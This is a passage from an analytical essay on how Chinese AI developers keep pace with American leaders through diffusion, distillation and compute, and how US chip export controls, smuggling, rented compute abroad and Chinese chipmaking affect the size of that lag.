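To see what this implies, hold the follower's own research at a constant speed a and suppose the leader halts with a gap of G. At first the follower moves quickly, because the gap is wide. As the gap closes, diffusion fades and only the follower's own research is left to cover the last stretch. It catches up after

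T = ln(1 + u)/δ, where u = δG/a

Here u is the ratio of the follower's progress from diffusion to its progress from its own research when the leader halts. If the follower had been keeping pace until then, its lag was G/(a + δG) months, and the catch-up time T divided by that lag is (1 + u) × ln(1 + u)/u. This ratio is close to 1 when u is small, so a follower that copies nothing and is six months behind needs six months to catch up. The ratio rises as the follower depends more on diffusion. When u is 3.9, diffusion supplies 80% of the follower's progress and catching up takes twice as long as the lag.

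Gan took a six-month lag and a 12-month catch-up time from the AI Futures Project's judgments and solved the full model for the values of a and δ that produce them. In this solution, diffusion closes 10.6% of the gap each month and supplies 81% of the follower's initial progress. The follower's own research runs at 13% of the leader's speed at the same capability and date, which is the speed the square-root rule gives for 1.7% of the leader's compute.

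None of these figures is a measurement. Gan calls the 81% "model-implied rather than directly measured", and the estimate depends heavily on the targets. In the simpler version with constant speeds, a 12-month catch-up time implies a diffusion share of 94% if the lag is four months and 58% if it is eight. No leader has stopped, so nobody has observed how long a follower would take to catch up with one that did.

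For comparison, Gan considers a follower that is also six months behind but has the leader's compute and copies nothing. If the leader halts, this follower catches up in 4.4 months rather than six, because it has more compute than the leader had when making the same progress.

The 1.7% is far below the published estimates of China's compute, which range from 1/14 to 1/5 of America's. Gan also solved the model for followers with more compute and the same six-month lag. With about 1/14 of the leader's compute, diffusion supplies 61% of the follower's progress and catching up takes 9.1 months. With between 1/6 and 1/5, diffusion supplies 41% and catching up takes 7.6 months. So if China's compute is close to the published estimates, either diffusion matters less than his main calibration implies or Chinese developers use their compute very inefficiently.

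The same reasoning applies to any lag. A follower that stays L months behind progresses as fast as the leader did L months ago, when the leader had less compute. If compute doubles every D months, the follower's own compute accounts for a fraction (s × 2^(L/D))^λ of its progress. The table uses D = 7 and λ = 0.5.

| Compute share | Lag with no diffusion | Progress explained by own compute, 4-month lag | Same, 8-month lag |
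|---|---|---|---|
| 1/5 | 16 months | 55% | 66% |
| 1/7 | 20 months | 46% | 56% |
| 1/9 | 22 months | 41% | 50% |
| 1/14 | 27 months | 33% | 40% |

At China's share of about 1/7, compute accounts for around half of the progress needed to hold a lag of four to eight months. The other half includes diffusion and everything else the formula leaves out, such as a large human workforce and better methods, so that half is closer to an upper limit on diffusion's contribution than an estimate of it. Compute accounts for less of the progress at a higher λ, for example 32% with λ = 1, the same share and an eight-month lag.

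In the model, a follower that depends on diffusion can stay close behind the leader much more easily than it can overtake it. Under Gan's calibration, the leader stays ahead if it spends at least 0.86% of its compute on making its models more capable, compared with 50% at full speed. If the follower had 1/7 of the leader's compute, that minimum would be about 7%.

### Copied models still need chips

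The most complete form of copying would be to steal the leader's best model. The thief's AI researchers would be as capable as the leader's, but it could run only as many as its own chips allowed. For a follower at s = 1/5, the theft would multiply effective research labor by 5 to 23, based on the figures Cunningham and colleagues collected for the quality of AI researchers. The follower would still have only a fifth of the leader's labor and run a fifth as many experiments.

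Anthropic argues that Chinese developers need a minimum amount of compute to distill effectively, so limits on chips would also limit distillation.

A single theft wouldn't keep a follower level with the leader for long. Suppose a follower with a seventh of the leader's compute copied all of the leader's software in one day, and research was fully automated from then on. With λ = 0.5 and compute doubling every 7 months, the follower would be about four months behind after seven months and eight months behind after 15. Evaluators measured these same lags in 2026, so a country in China's position would have to copy repeatedly to stay where it is.

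If the follower lacks the chips to run enough AI researchers, it could use the leader's models over the internet, and those models would run on the leader's chips. Scenario two in Anthropic's policy paper, in which China stays close behind in 2028, depends partly on such access. But the follower would still need its own chips for experiments, so this access would help little if research is limited by compute.

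### If the leaders kept their best models internal

If a developer used its best model only for its own research, followers could not learn from the model's outputs or use it for their own work. Diffusion would continue in other ways, because employees would still change jobs and thieves would have a stronger reason to steal the model.

In Gan's full model, a follower takes 12 months to catch a leader that has halted. Halving the rate of diffusion raises this to 14.9 months, while cutting the follower's own research speed by a quarter raises it to 13.5. Slower diffusion has a larger effect when the leader is still moving. In the version with constant speeds, the gap settles at (v − a)/δ, where v is the leader's speed, a is the follower's own research speed and δ is the rate of diffusion, so halving δ doubles the gap.

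If diffusion instead stopped completely when the lag was eight months, with s = 1/7 and research fully automated, the lag would grow to about 12 months after one year and 15 after two, and keep rising towards 20. These figures use the same values as the single theft. On these assumptions, Anthropic's claim that tighter controls on chips and distillation could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months is plausible, but only if the other channels of diffusion also close.

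Cyber tasks offer a partial test of whether followers keep up through distillation, or learning from a leader's answers, because American developers try to stop their public models from helping with attacks. In one CAISI test cited by Anthropic, American models complied with 8% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 94% for a DeepSeek model. A follower using distillation would therefore see few examples of attacks, and The Decoder suggests that this may explain why Kimi K3 did so badly at writing them. The lag on cyber tasks is six to seven months, compared with an average of four on general ability. But Epoch AI also found a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly, a skill that no developer has a reason to withhold. Both lags may be longer because the tests measure skills that Chinese developers haven't concentrated on.

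American companies have also made distillation harder. Anthropic described stronger defenses in October 2026, and some developers now hide the step-by-step reasoning their models produce before answering. Tom's Hardware reported that DeepSeek was struggling with these changes, and it expects the lag of open-weight models to grow from between three and six months to as much as nine. In November, the best Chinese model scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis index and the best American model scored 65.

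The US government had tightened its rules on renting chips to Chinese companies at about the same time, and Z.ai reportedly delayed releases because it had less access to chips. Artificial Analysis had also changed its method in recent weeks. We can't tell how much of the wider gap comes from each cause.

Withholding models also costs the leader revenue that would have paid for more chips. It would make the lead harder for outsiders to measure too. If the leader released only older models, the published lag could stay at a few months while the gap between the models each side used for research grew much larger.

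## Can the follower raise its compute share before the lead is settled?

A country's compute share can change fast because most AI chips are new. The world's stock grew 2.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, so more than 60% of it was less than a year old. At that pace, chips sold in 2027 and 2028 will supply 85% of the world's compute at the end of 2028. If AI takes over research around then, the share that matters will depend mostly on who can get chips in those two years.

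China starts with about a seventh of America's compute. The table shows how that share would change if American compute kept growing 2.6-fold a year from the end of 2026.

| Yearly growth of China's compute | End of 2028 | End of 2030 | End of 2033 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 1/12 | 1/20 | 1/44 |
| 2.6-fold | 1/7 | 1/7 | 1/7 |
| 3.5-fold | 1/4 | about 1/2 | 1.1 times America's |

To follow the bottom row, Chinese developers would have to expand a third faster than American companies that outspent them about four to one in 2025. But American compute can't keep growing at this rate for long, because the stock would be 800 times as large by the end of 2033. When American growth slows, the follower can gain share without growing as fast, provided it can still buy chips or make its own.

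### American export controls since 2022

The United States started restricting exports of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China in October 2022. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has mostly tightened the controls since then, though law firm Morrison Foerster's briefing *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes the expansion as coming "in fits and starts".

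An October 2023 rule banned exports of advanced chips to third countries if they were for a company based in China. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), the rule didn't clearly apply to a data center abroad that kept the chips and sold their computing power to Chinese customers, and Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand soon ranked among the ten largest importers of AI chips. In January 2025 the departing Biden administration issued a worldwide licensing system, the AI Diffusion Rule. The Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce the system, and took 18 months to replace it.

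In between, it loosened the controls. Trump said in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell approved Chinese customers the H200, which does arithmetic as fast as the H100 and has more memory. In January 2026 BIS stopped refusing such licenses by default and began judging them case by case. Under the conditions listed in Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026), Nvidia could send China at most half as many chips as it shipped to American customers, independent testers in the United States had to check them, and the US government collected a 25% tariff on the way.

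### What the H200 licenses delivered

Two months after Trump's decision, a Commerce Department official told Congress that Nvidia hadn't sold any H200s to China, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). More Chinese companies had licenses by July, but deliveries were negligible, according to Li (2026) in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*. The first deliveries went to ByteDance and Tencent in August. The US allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland, according to James (2026) in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*.

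Nvidia then reported $2.4 billion of sales to China in the quarter ending October 25, for the H200 and other licensed chips of the same generation. On November 17 it said it had stopped shipping them, but didn't say why or whether the halt was permanent.

By that time Beijing was a bigger obstacle to Chinese purchases of American chips than Washington. Financial Express, citing Reuters, reports that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong pending permission to enter the mainland, while several large internet companies had each received about 10,000. *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, says the Chinese government was encouraging companies to avoid American chips "unless absolutely necessary" and was reportedly planning to cap imports.

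The figure of 600,000 is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. At the prices in Epoch's smuggling cases, $2.4 billion buys 100,000 to 140,000 H100 equivalents (H100e), and in August Nvidia had put its revenue from Chinese data centers near zero. Either many of the chips in Hong Kong don't yet appear in its sales, or one of the reports is wrong. If 600,000 is right, Beijing was holding back more compute than ChinaTalk's median estimate of what smugglers had brought into China by the end of 2025. Adding those chips to the 2.8 million H100e that Chinese developers could use at that point would have cut China's eventual lag by about two months.

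### Renting abroad and smuggling

Rented chips were the largest source of Chinese compute at the end of 2025, at about 1 million H100e. According to BIS (2026), an American rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 is meant to stop companies from getting around the export controls through data centers in third countries.

Anyone who exports or transfers advanced chips now needs a license if they know the chips are going to a data center, anywhere in the world, that gives companies based in China more computing power than the equivalent of about 750 H100s (The Vanguard USA, *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad*, 2026). The rule also covers chips already in place if the owner later starts renting them to Chinese customers. Data centers that already served such customers have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets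 Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need licenses too, unless the buyer is an American company that meets reporting requirements.

If the rule removed all of China's rented compute, Chinese developers would lose more than a third of the total they had at the end of 2025. With compute doubling every 7 months, their eventual lag would grow by about four and a half months.

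The American stock of AI chips would probably grow at the same time. The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) reports a forecast by the investment bank Jefferies that the rule could reduce Nvidia's data-center revenue next year by $44 billion to $62 billion, or 10% to 14% of data-center sales at their latest quarterly rate. But Nvidia expects to lose no revenue, because it has a backlog of orders from other customers. The chips that data centers in Malaysia can no longer buy will therefore go to other customers, and American companies buy most of the world's AI chips.

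Chinese companies could still rent some compute under the rule. BIS decides on licenses case by case and exempts computing used only for commercial recommendation systems, such as those that choose videos for users. The threshold applies to one data center or a group of linked ones, so a company could apparently stay under it by renting smaller amounts in several unconnected data centers. Even 750 H100s running for about five months could supply as many chip-hours as DeepSeek-V3's final training run used.

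The legal basis for restricting remote access is also uncertain. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), another law firm's briefing, reports that BIS used to advise companies that its regulations did not cover providing computing capacity as a service. BIS had also asked Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it lacked the power to impose such restrictions itself. The House passed the bill 369 to 22 in January 2026, but the Senate has not. BIS now takes the position that renting these chips to Chinese companies has been illegal since 2023.

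Smugglers supply less compute than foreign data centers do, but single cases can be large. Anthropic cites a prosecution in which the government accuses a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others of diverting $2.5 billion of servers to China. At Epoch's prices, that is 110,000 to 140,000 H100e, roughly a sixth to a fifth of Epoch's median estimate for all smuggling through 2025. BIS had about $200 million in 2025 to enforce controls on the whole trade. The AI Futures Project thought a few hundred million dollars more would be enough to "decisively win the AI race", and cited a think tank's proposal for $57 million, including $12 million for a chip registry and random inspections.

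Congress is moving toward electronic tracking instead. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that in early December 2026 leaders of both chambers agreed to attach three bills to the annual defense bill, which has passed every year for half a century. The Chip Security Act would require exported AI chips to have a mechanism for tracking their location or the owner's inventory. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales to China of chips as good as Nvidia's Blackwell generation for at least 18 months, until about mid-2028, and includes its own limits on remote access. The Match Act concerns chipmaking equipment. Nvidia now requires some cloud companies abroad to install its own tracking software, although its industry group had called tracking untested and possibly infeasible.

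The controls could also loosen again. The Treasury Department and the National Security Council directed the writing of the November rule, which WilmerHale takes as a sign that American agencies disagreed about issuing it. Trump met Xi Jinping days later on friendly terms. China has threatened countermeasures. Its suspension of a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was due to expire later that month, according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*.

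### How many chips China can make

If imports, rentals and smuggling all dried up, China would depend on its own factories. Three problems limit their output.

One is lithography, the step that prints a circuit's pattern onto a silicon wafer with light. The finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet light, and only ASML, a Dutch company, makes machines that use it. ASML cannot sell them to China. SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, uses older machines that use light with a longer wavelength, so it has to expose the same layer several times to get fine detail. This takes longer and causes more defects.

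The defects lower the yield, the fraction of chips on each wafer that work. SMIC therefore gets fewer usable chips from the same equipment than TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes nearly all of the world's best AI chips. The AI Futures Project says that SMIC's chips also perform worse. Huawei has relied on TSMC wafers, but that supply faces tighter controls.

High-bandwidth memory is the remaining problem. These memory stacks sit beside the processor and feed it data, and without them a fast chip sits idle much of the time. Anthropic says that China can't yet make the stacks at scale.

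Huawei's server design also uses chips less efficiently. According to the AI Futures Project, Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 server needs about twice the wafer area and twice the memory area to match the performance of Nvidia's best server. Huawei built it with Taiwanese wafers and South Korean memory, so it could need even more area once Huawei has to use Chinese wafers and memory.

Anthropic cites an analysis of Huawei's and Nvidia's product plans, which projects that Huawei will make 4% as much compute as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. If the world's stock grows 2.6-fold in 2026, as it did in the year to mid-2026, it will gain about 32 million H100e. Nvidia would make no more than that, so Huawei would add at most 1.3 million. China would need about 3.2 million to keep its tenth of the world's compute, so more than half would have to come from smaller Chinese makers, imports or smuggling.

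The outlook for 2027 is worse. If China ended 2026 with 10% of the world's compute and then added only Huawei's chips for a year, while world growth continued at the same pace, it would have about 5% at the end of 2027. Its compute relative to America's would roughly halve, which would add one doubling time of compute, or about 7 months, to the eventual lag. Smaller Chinese chipmakers would soften the decline, but they produced much less than Huawei up to 2025.

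The market research firm TrendForce, in a forecast cited by CSIS, expects Chinese companies to supply 50% of China's AI chip market in 2026. This forecast measures how China's purchases divide between domestic and foreign suppliers. American chips have become so hard to get that the domestic share would rise even if Huawei made no more chips than before. The comparison with Nvidia, which sounds much less favorable to China, is the one that bears on s.

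How long this lasts will depend on chipmaking equipment. ASML still expects China to provide about a fifth of its revenue in 2026, all of it from less advanced machines. The Match Act would restrict sales and maintenance of these machines by pressing the Netherlands and Japan to adopt American rules. Eastland reports that a late change to the bill would let companies service restricted machines they have already sold, but only with American permission. The earlier text banned such work outright.

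### Two clocks

The AI Futures Project argued in 2025 that the value of the controls depends on whether AI takes over AI research before China can make advanced chips in large numbers. The group expected AI to take over AI research in 2027 or 2028. It expected China to reach large-scale chip production in the early 2030s if America kept enforcing its controls as loosely as it then did. It thought that strict enforcement, extended to equipment and components, could delay that production until the late 2030s.

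On those dates, the controls hold China back through the whole decisive period. If automating AI research instead took until the 2030s, the group agreed that China would "be in a strong position". China's large electricity supply would also help more by then. The group thinks power matters less than chips until 2028, because America can probably find enough power for the chips it has.

As of 2026, there are reasons to expect automated research both later and sooner. The group's newer model added three to five years to its date for fully automated coding. That would move 2027–2028 to 2030–2033, just when loose enforcement would let China make its own chips. But AI progress since then has been fast, and in six months Claude went from leading almost none of Anthropic's research work to leading about a quarter of it. Anthropic expects transformative AI, with effects on the scale of an economic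 revolution, to exist by 2028, and its policy argument is much stronger if that happens.

Chinese chipmaking has not caught up sooner than the group expected, and Huawei's planned output is falling relative to Nvidia's. Beijing's refusal of H200s should help Chinese chipmakers later in the decade by giving them customers who would otherwise have bought American chips, but it leaves Chinese AI developers with less compute now. A government that expected AI to take over research in 2028 would have little reason to make that trade, so Beijing probably expects a longer contest or doubts that the sales would have continued.

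Which export controls matter most also depends on when AI takes over research. Chip controls act quickly, because most of the world's compute is always less than a year old. A year of strict enforcement before 2028 would reduce China's share of compute in 2028 more than all the controls from 2022 to 2025 did. Equipment controls act slowly, because they limit factories that take years to build. The equipment controls in the Match Act will hardly affect the outcome if AI takes over research in 2028, but they could matter more than anything else Congress is considering if that happens in 2033.

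Both timelines assume that Taiwan keeps making chips. A reader of the AI Futures Project's article asked why it left out a Chinese invasion, which would cut off America's main supplier. American compute would then stop growing, while China's would grow as fast as its own factories could make chips. Even so, China would close the gap slowly. At 1.3 million H100e a year, the highest output the 4% estimate allows for Huawei in 2026, China would need about ten years to match the compute America held at the end of 2025.

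### From capability to revenue to chips

Better models earn more money, which buys chips for the next models. This loop can increase the leader's share of compute even without export controls. According to Anthropic's paper, Chinese developers have too few chips and also too little revenue and capital to pay for enough of them.

A short calculation shows when the loop favors the leader. Suppose a developer's revenue, as a fraction of the leader's, equals the ratio of their total capability inputs, A × T, raised to a power m. If research is compute-bound, that ratio settles at s^(1+r). If both developers spend the same fraction of their revenue on chips at the same price, the follower buys

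s^(m(1+r))

times as many as the leader. Its share falls if m(1+r) is above 1. At r = 1 that means m above 1/2, so the leader pulls further ahead if a model with a quarter of its capability inputs earns less than half its revenue.

Copying weakens the loop. If the follower always has the leader's algorithms, the ratio of A × T is s, and the follower's share falls only if m is above 1. If the follower lost access to the leader's ideas, its software would fall behind and its revenue would pay for fewer chips. Higher prices also put the follower at a disadvantage. The AI Futures Project estimated that compute costs Chinese companies 60% more, in which case equal spending buys them about 63% as much.

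There seems to be no published estimate of m. It would be high if most customers wanted the best model available, and low if a cheap model were good enough for most work. Anthropic says that businesses adopt Chinese open-weight models less than the leading closed ones, and that investors have begun to worry about how their developers will make money. This suggests that m is fairly high, but Anthropic competes with those developers.

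Money from outside AI can break the loop. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent earn large sums from other businesses, and the Chinese government has put tens of billions of dollars into AI and chips. Chinese companies could pay for the H200s they were licensed to buy, so in 2026 the supply of chips held them back more than their revenue did. If the export controls ended, revenue would probably matter more.

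### Could automated research make more chips?

AI systems that can do AI research could presumably also help design chips and run factories. Anthropic expects advanced models to shorten research cycles in semiconductors, and sees this as one way a lead in AI could spread to other technologies.

Design is the easier case, because much of it is software work that engineers can check by simulation. If AI engineers helped Huawei eliminate its twofold disadvantage in wafer and memory area, it could make twice as much compute from the same limited supplies. That would shorten China's lag by up to one doubling time, but only once the new chips had replaced most of the old ones. American designers would have more capable AI engineers working on the same problem, which would offset some of the gain.

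Manufacturing is harder to speed up. Engineers raise yields by running wafers through hundreds of steps and measuring what went wrong, and each trial takes weeks or months however quickly they analyze the results. A shortage of experiments therefore limits what extra labor can achieve, as it can in AI research, but these experiments need a factory. Machines that print chips with extreme ultraviolet light also need precise mirrors and light sources that only a few suppliers know how to make.

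The follower's one advantage here is knowing that these machines work and roughly how, so its engineers have far fewer dead ends to explore than ASML's did. Automated research could shorten that search, but it seems unlikely to help before 2028, because China would need factories full of working machines by then.

### A trailing company outside China

A trailing company in a country that can buy chips freely can see its compute share change within months. During 2025, Anthropic rose from 54% of OpenAI's compute to 68%, while SpaceXAI fell from 51% to 35% even though its compute tripled. If Anthropic and OpenAI had both kept growing at their 2025 rates, Anthropic would have 87% of OpenAI's compute by the end of 2026.

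Anthropic's deal with SpaceX shows how quickly a company can buy more compute. The Colossus 1 data center alone added almost a quarter of the compute Anthropic had at the end of 2025. By the lag formula, that gains Anthropic about two months on OpenAI. A Chinese company would now need an American license to sign such a contract legally.

This doesn't make a trailing company safe. It has to pay for the compute, and investors will fund a deal the size of Anthropic's only if they think the company can catch up or earn enough from second place. New chips are also scarce, and Nvidia has reported a backlog for its latest generation, so the quickest way to get compute is often to rent it from a rival, as Anthropic did. Rivals are more willing to rent out chips when they have spare ones. If AI systems did most research and every chip could be used to run more of them, the leader would have much less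 reason to rent chips to a competitor.

### The arguments over tighter controls

Anthropic wants Washington to close the gaps in its export controls through stricter enforcement against smuggling, limits on foreign data centers and tighter rules on chipmaking equipment. One study it cites estimates that, with stronger limits on access to American compute, the United States would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector. Increasing the American advantage from the present sevenfold to that level would lengthen China's eventual lag by four or five months. The November rule and the bills in the defense package would enact much of this program. As evidence that the controls work, Anthropic quotes an executive at a large Chinese cloud company, who called the effect of supplying China with controlled American chips "huge, really huge".

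Critics answer that the controls are pushing China to build its own industry. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued for years that keeping American companies out of China helps their Chinese competitors. BIS took a similar view when it approved the H200, saying that sales under controlled conditions would strengthen American technology. CSIS reports that Chinese buyers are turning to domestic suppliers for both advanced and older chips, and links this to the controls.

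Anthropic replies that China began trying to make its own chips years before the controls, with the Made in China 2025 plan and a national investment fund. It sees little evidence that this effort will threaten American leadership in compute. The same cloud executive dismissed the idea that importing American chips would slow the move to self-reliance. That fits what happened in 2026, when Washington offered H200s and Beijing kept most of them out while steering buyers toward domestic chips, so the offer didn't slow localization. But Beijing may have refused because it had learned from earlier controls not to depend on American suppliers. If so, the controls have already had the effect the critics warn of, and lifting them might not undo it.

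Both sides can be right, because export controls can reduce China's compute in 2027 and still strengthen its chipmakers in 2032. Such controls would benefit Washington on balance if AI research is automated early, but not if it is automated late.

Another objection to the controls is their cost to American companies. Asia Society's *Rethinking the Small Yard High Fence* says that the equipment controls have caused major harm to the American toolmakers that dominated the market. CSIS's *Export Controls* argues that the government should use export controls as a narrow security tool and leave production decisions to companies. It opposed further limits on the H200, arguing that the H200 and Nvidia's newer chips have separate supply chains, so selling H200s to China doesn't take newer chips from American customers. If that is right, each H200 exported helped American sales without lowering America's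 compute, but it still raised China's compute and so didn't help the American lead.

Another criticism is that the controls target the wrong contest, because leading in AI research may matter less than putting AI to use across an economy, and China may be better at that. Anthropic partly agrees. It lists domestic adoption and worldwide distribution as separate fronts, and warns that China could make up for weaker models by adopting them faster and selling them cheaply abroad. In one of its scenarios, Huawei and Alibaba run good-enough models in data centers across poorer countries. The data centers use older Chinese chips, which China can spare because it meets its own needs with American ones.

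Chip controls slow deployment as well as research, as Anthropic argues, because using AI also takes compute. But they slow deployment less, because chips such as the H20 can still serve users well and models become cheaper to run every year. China might have too few chips to run the experiments it needs to lead in research, but still enough to put AI into most of its factories and offices.
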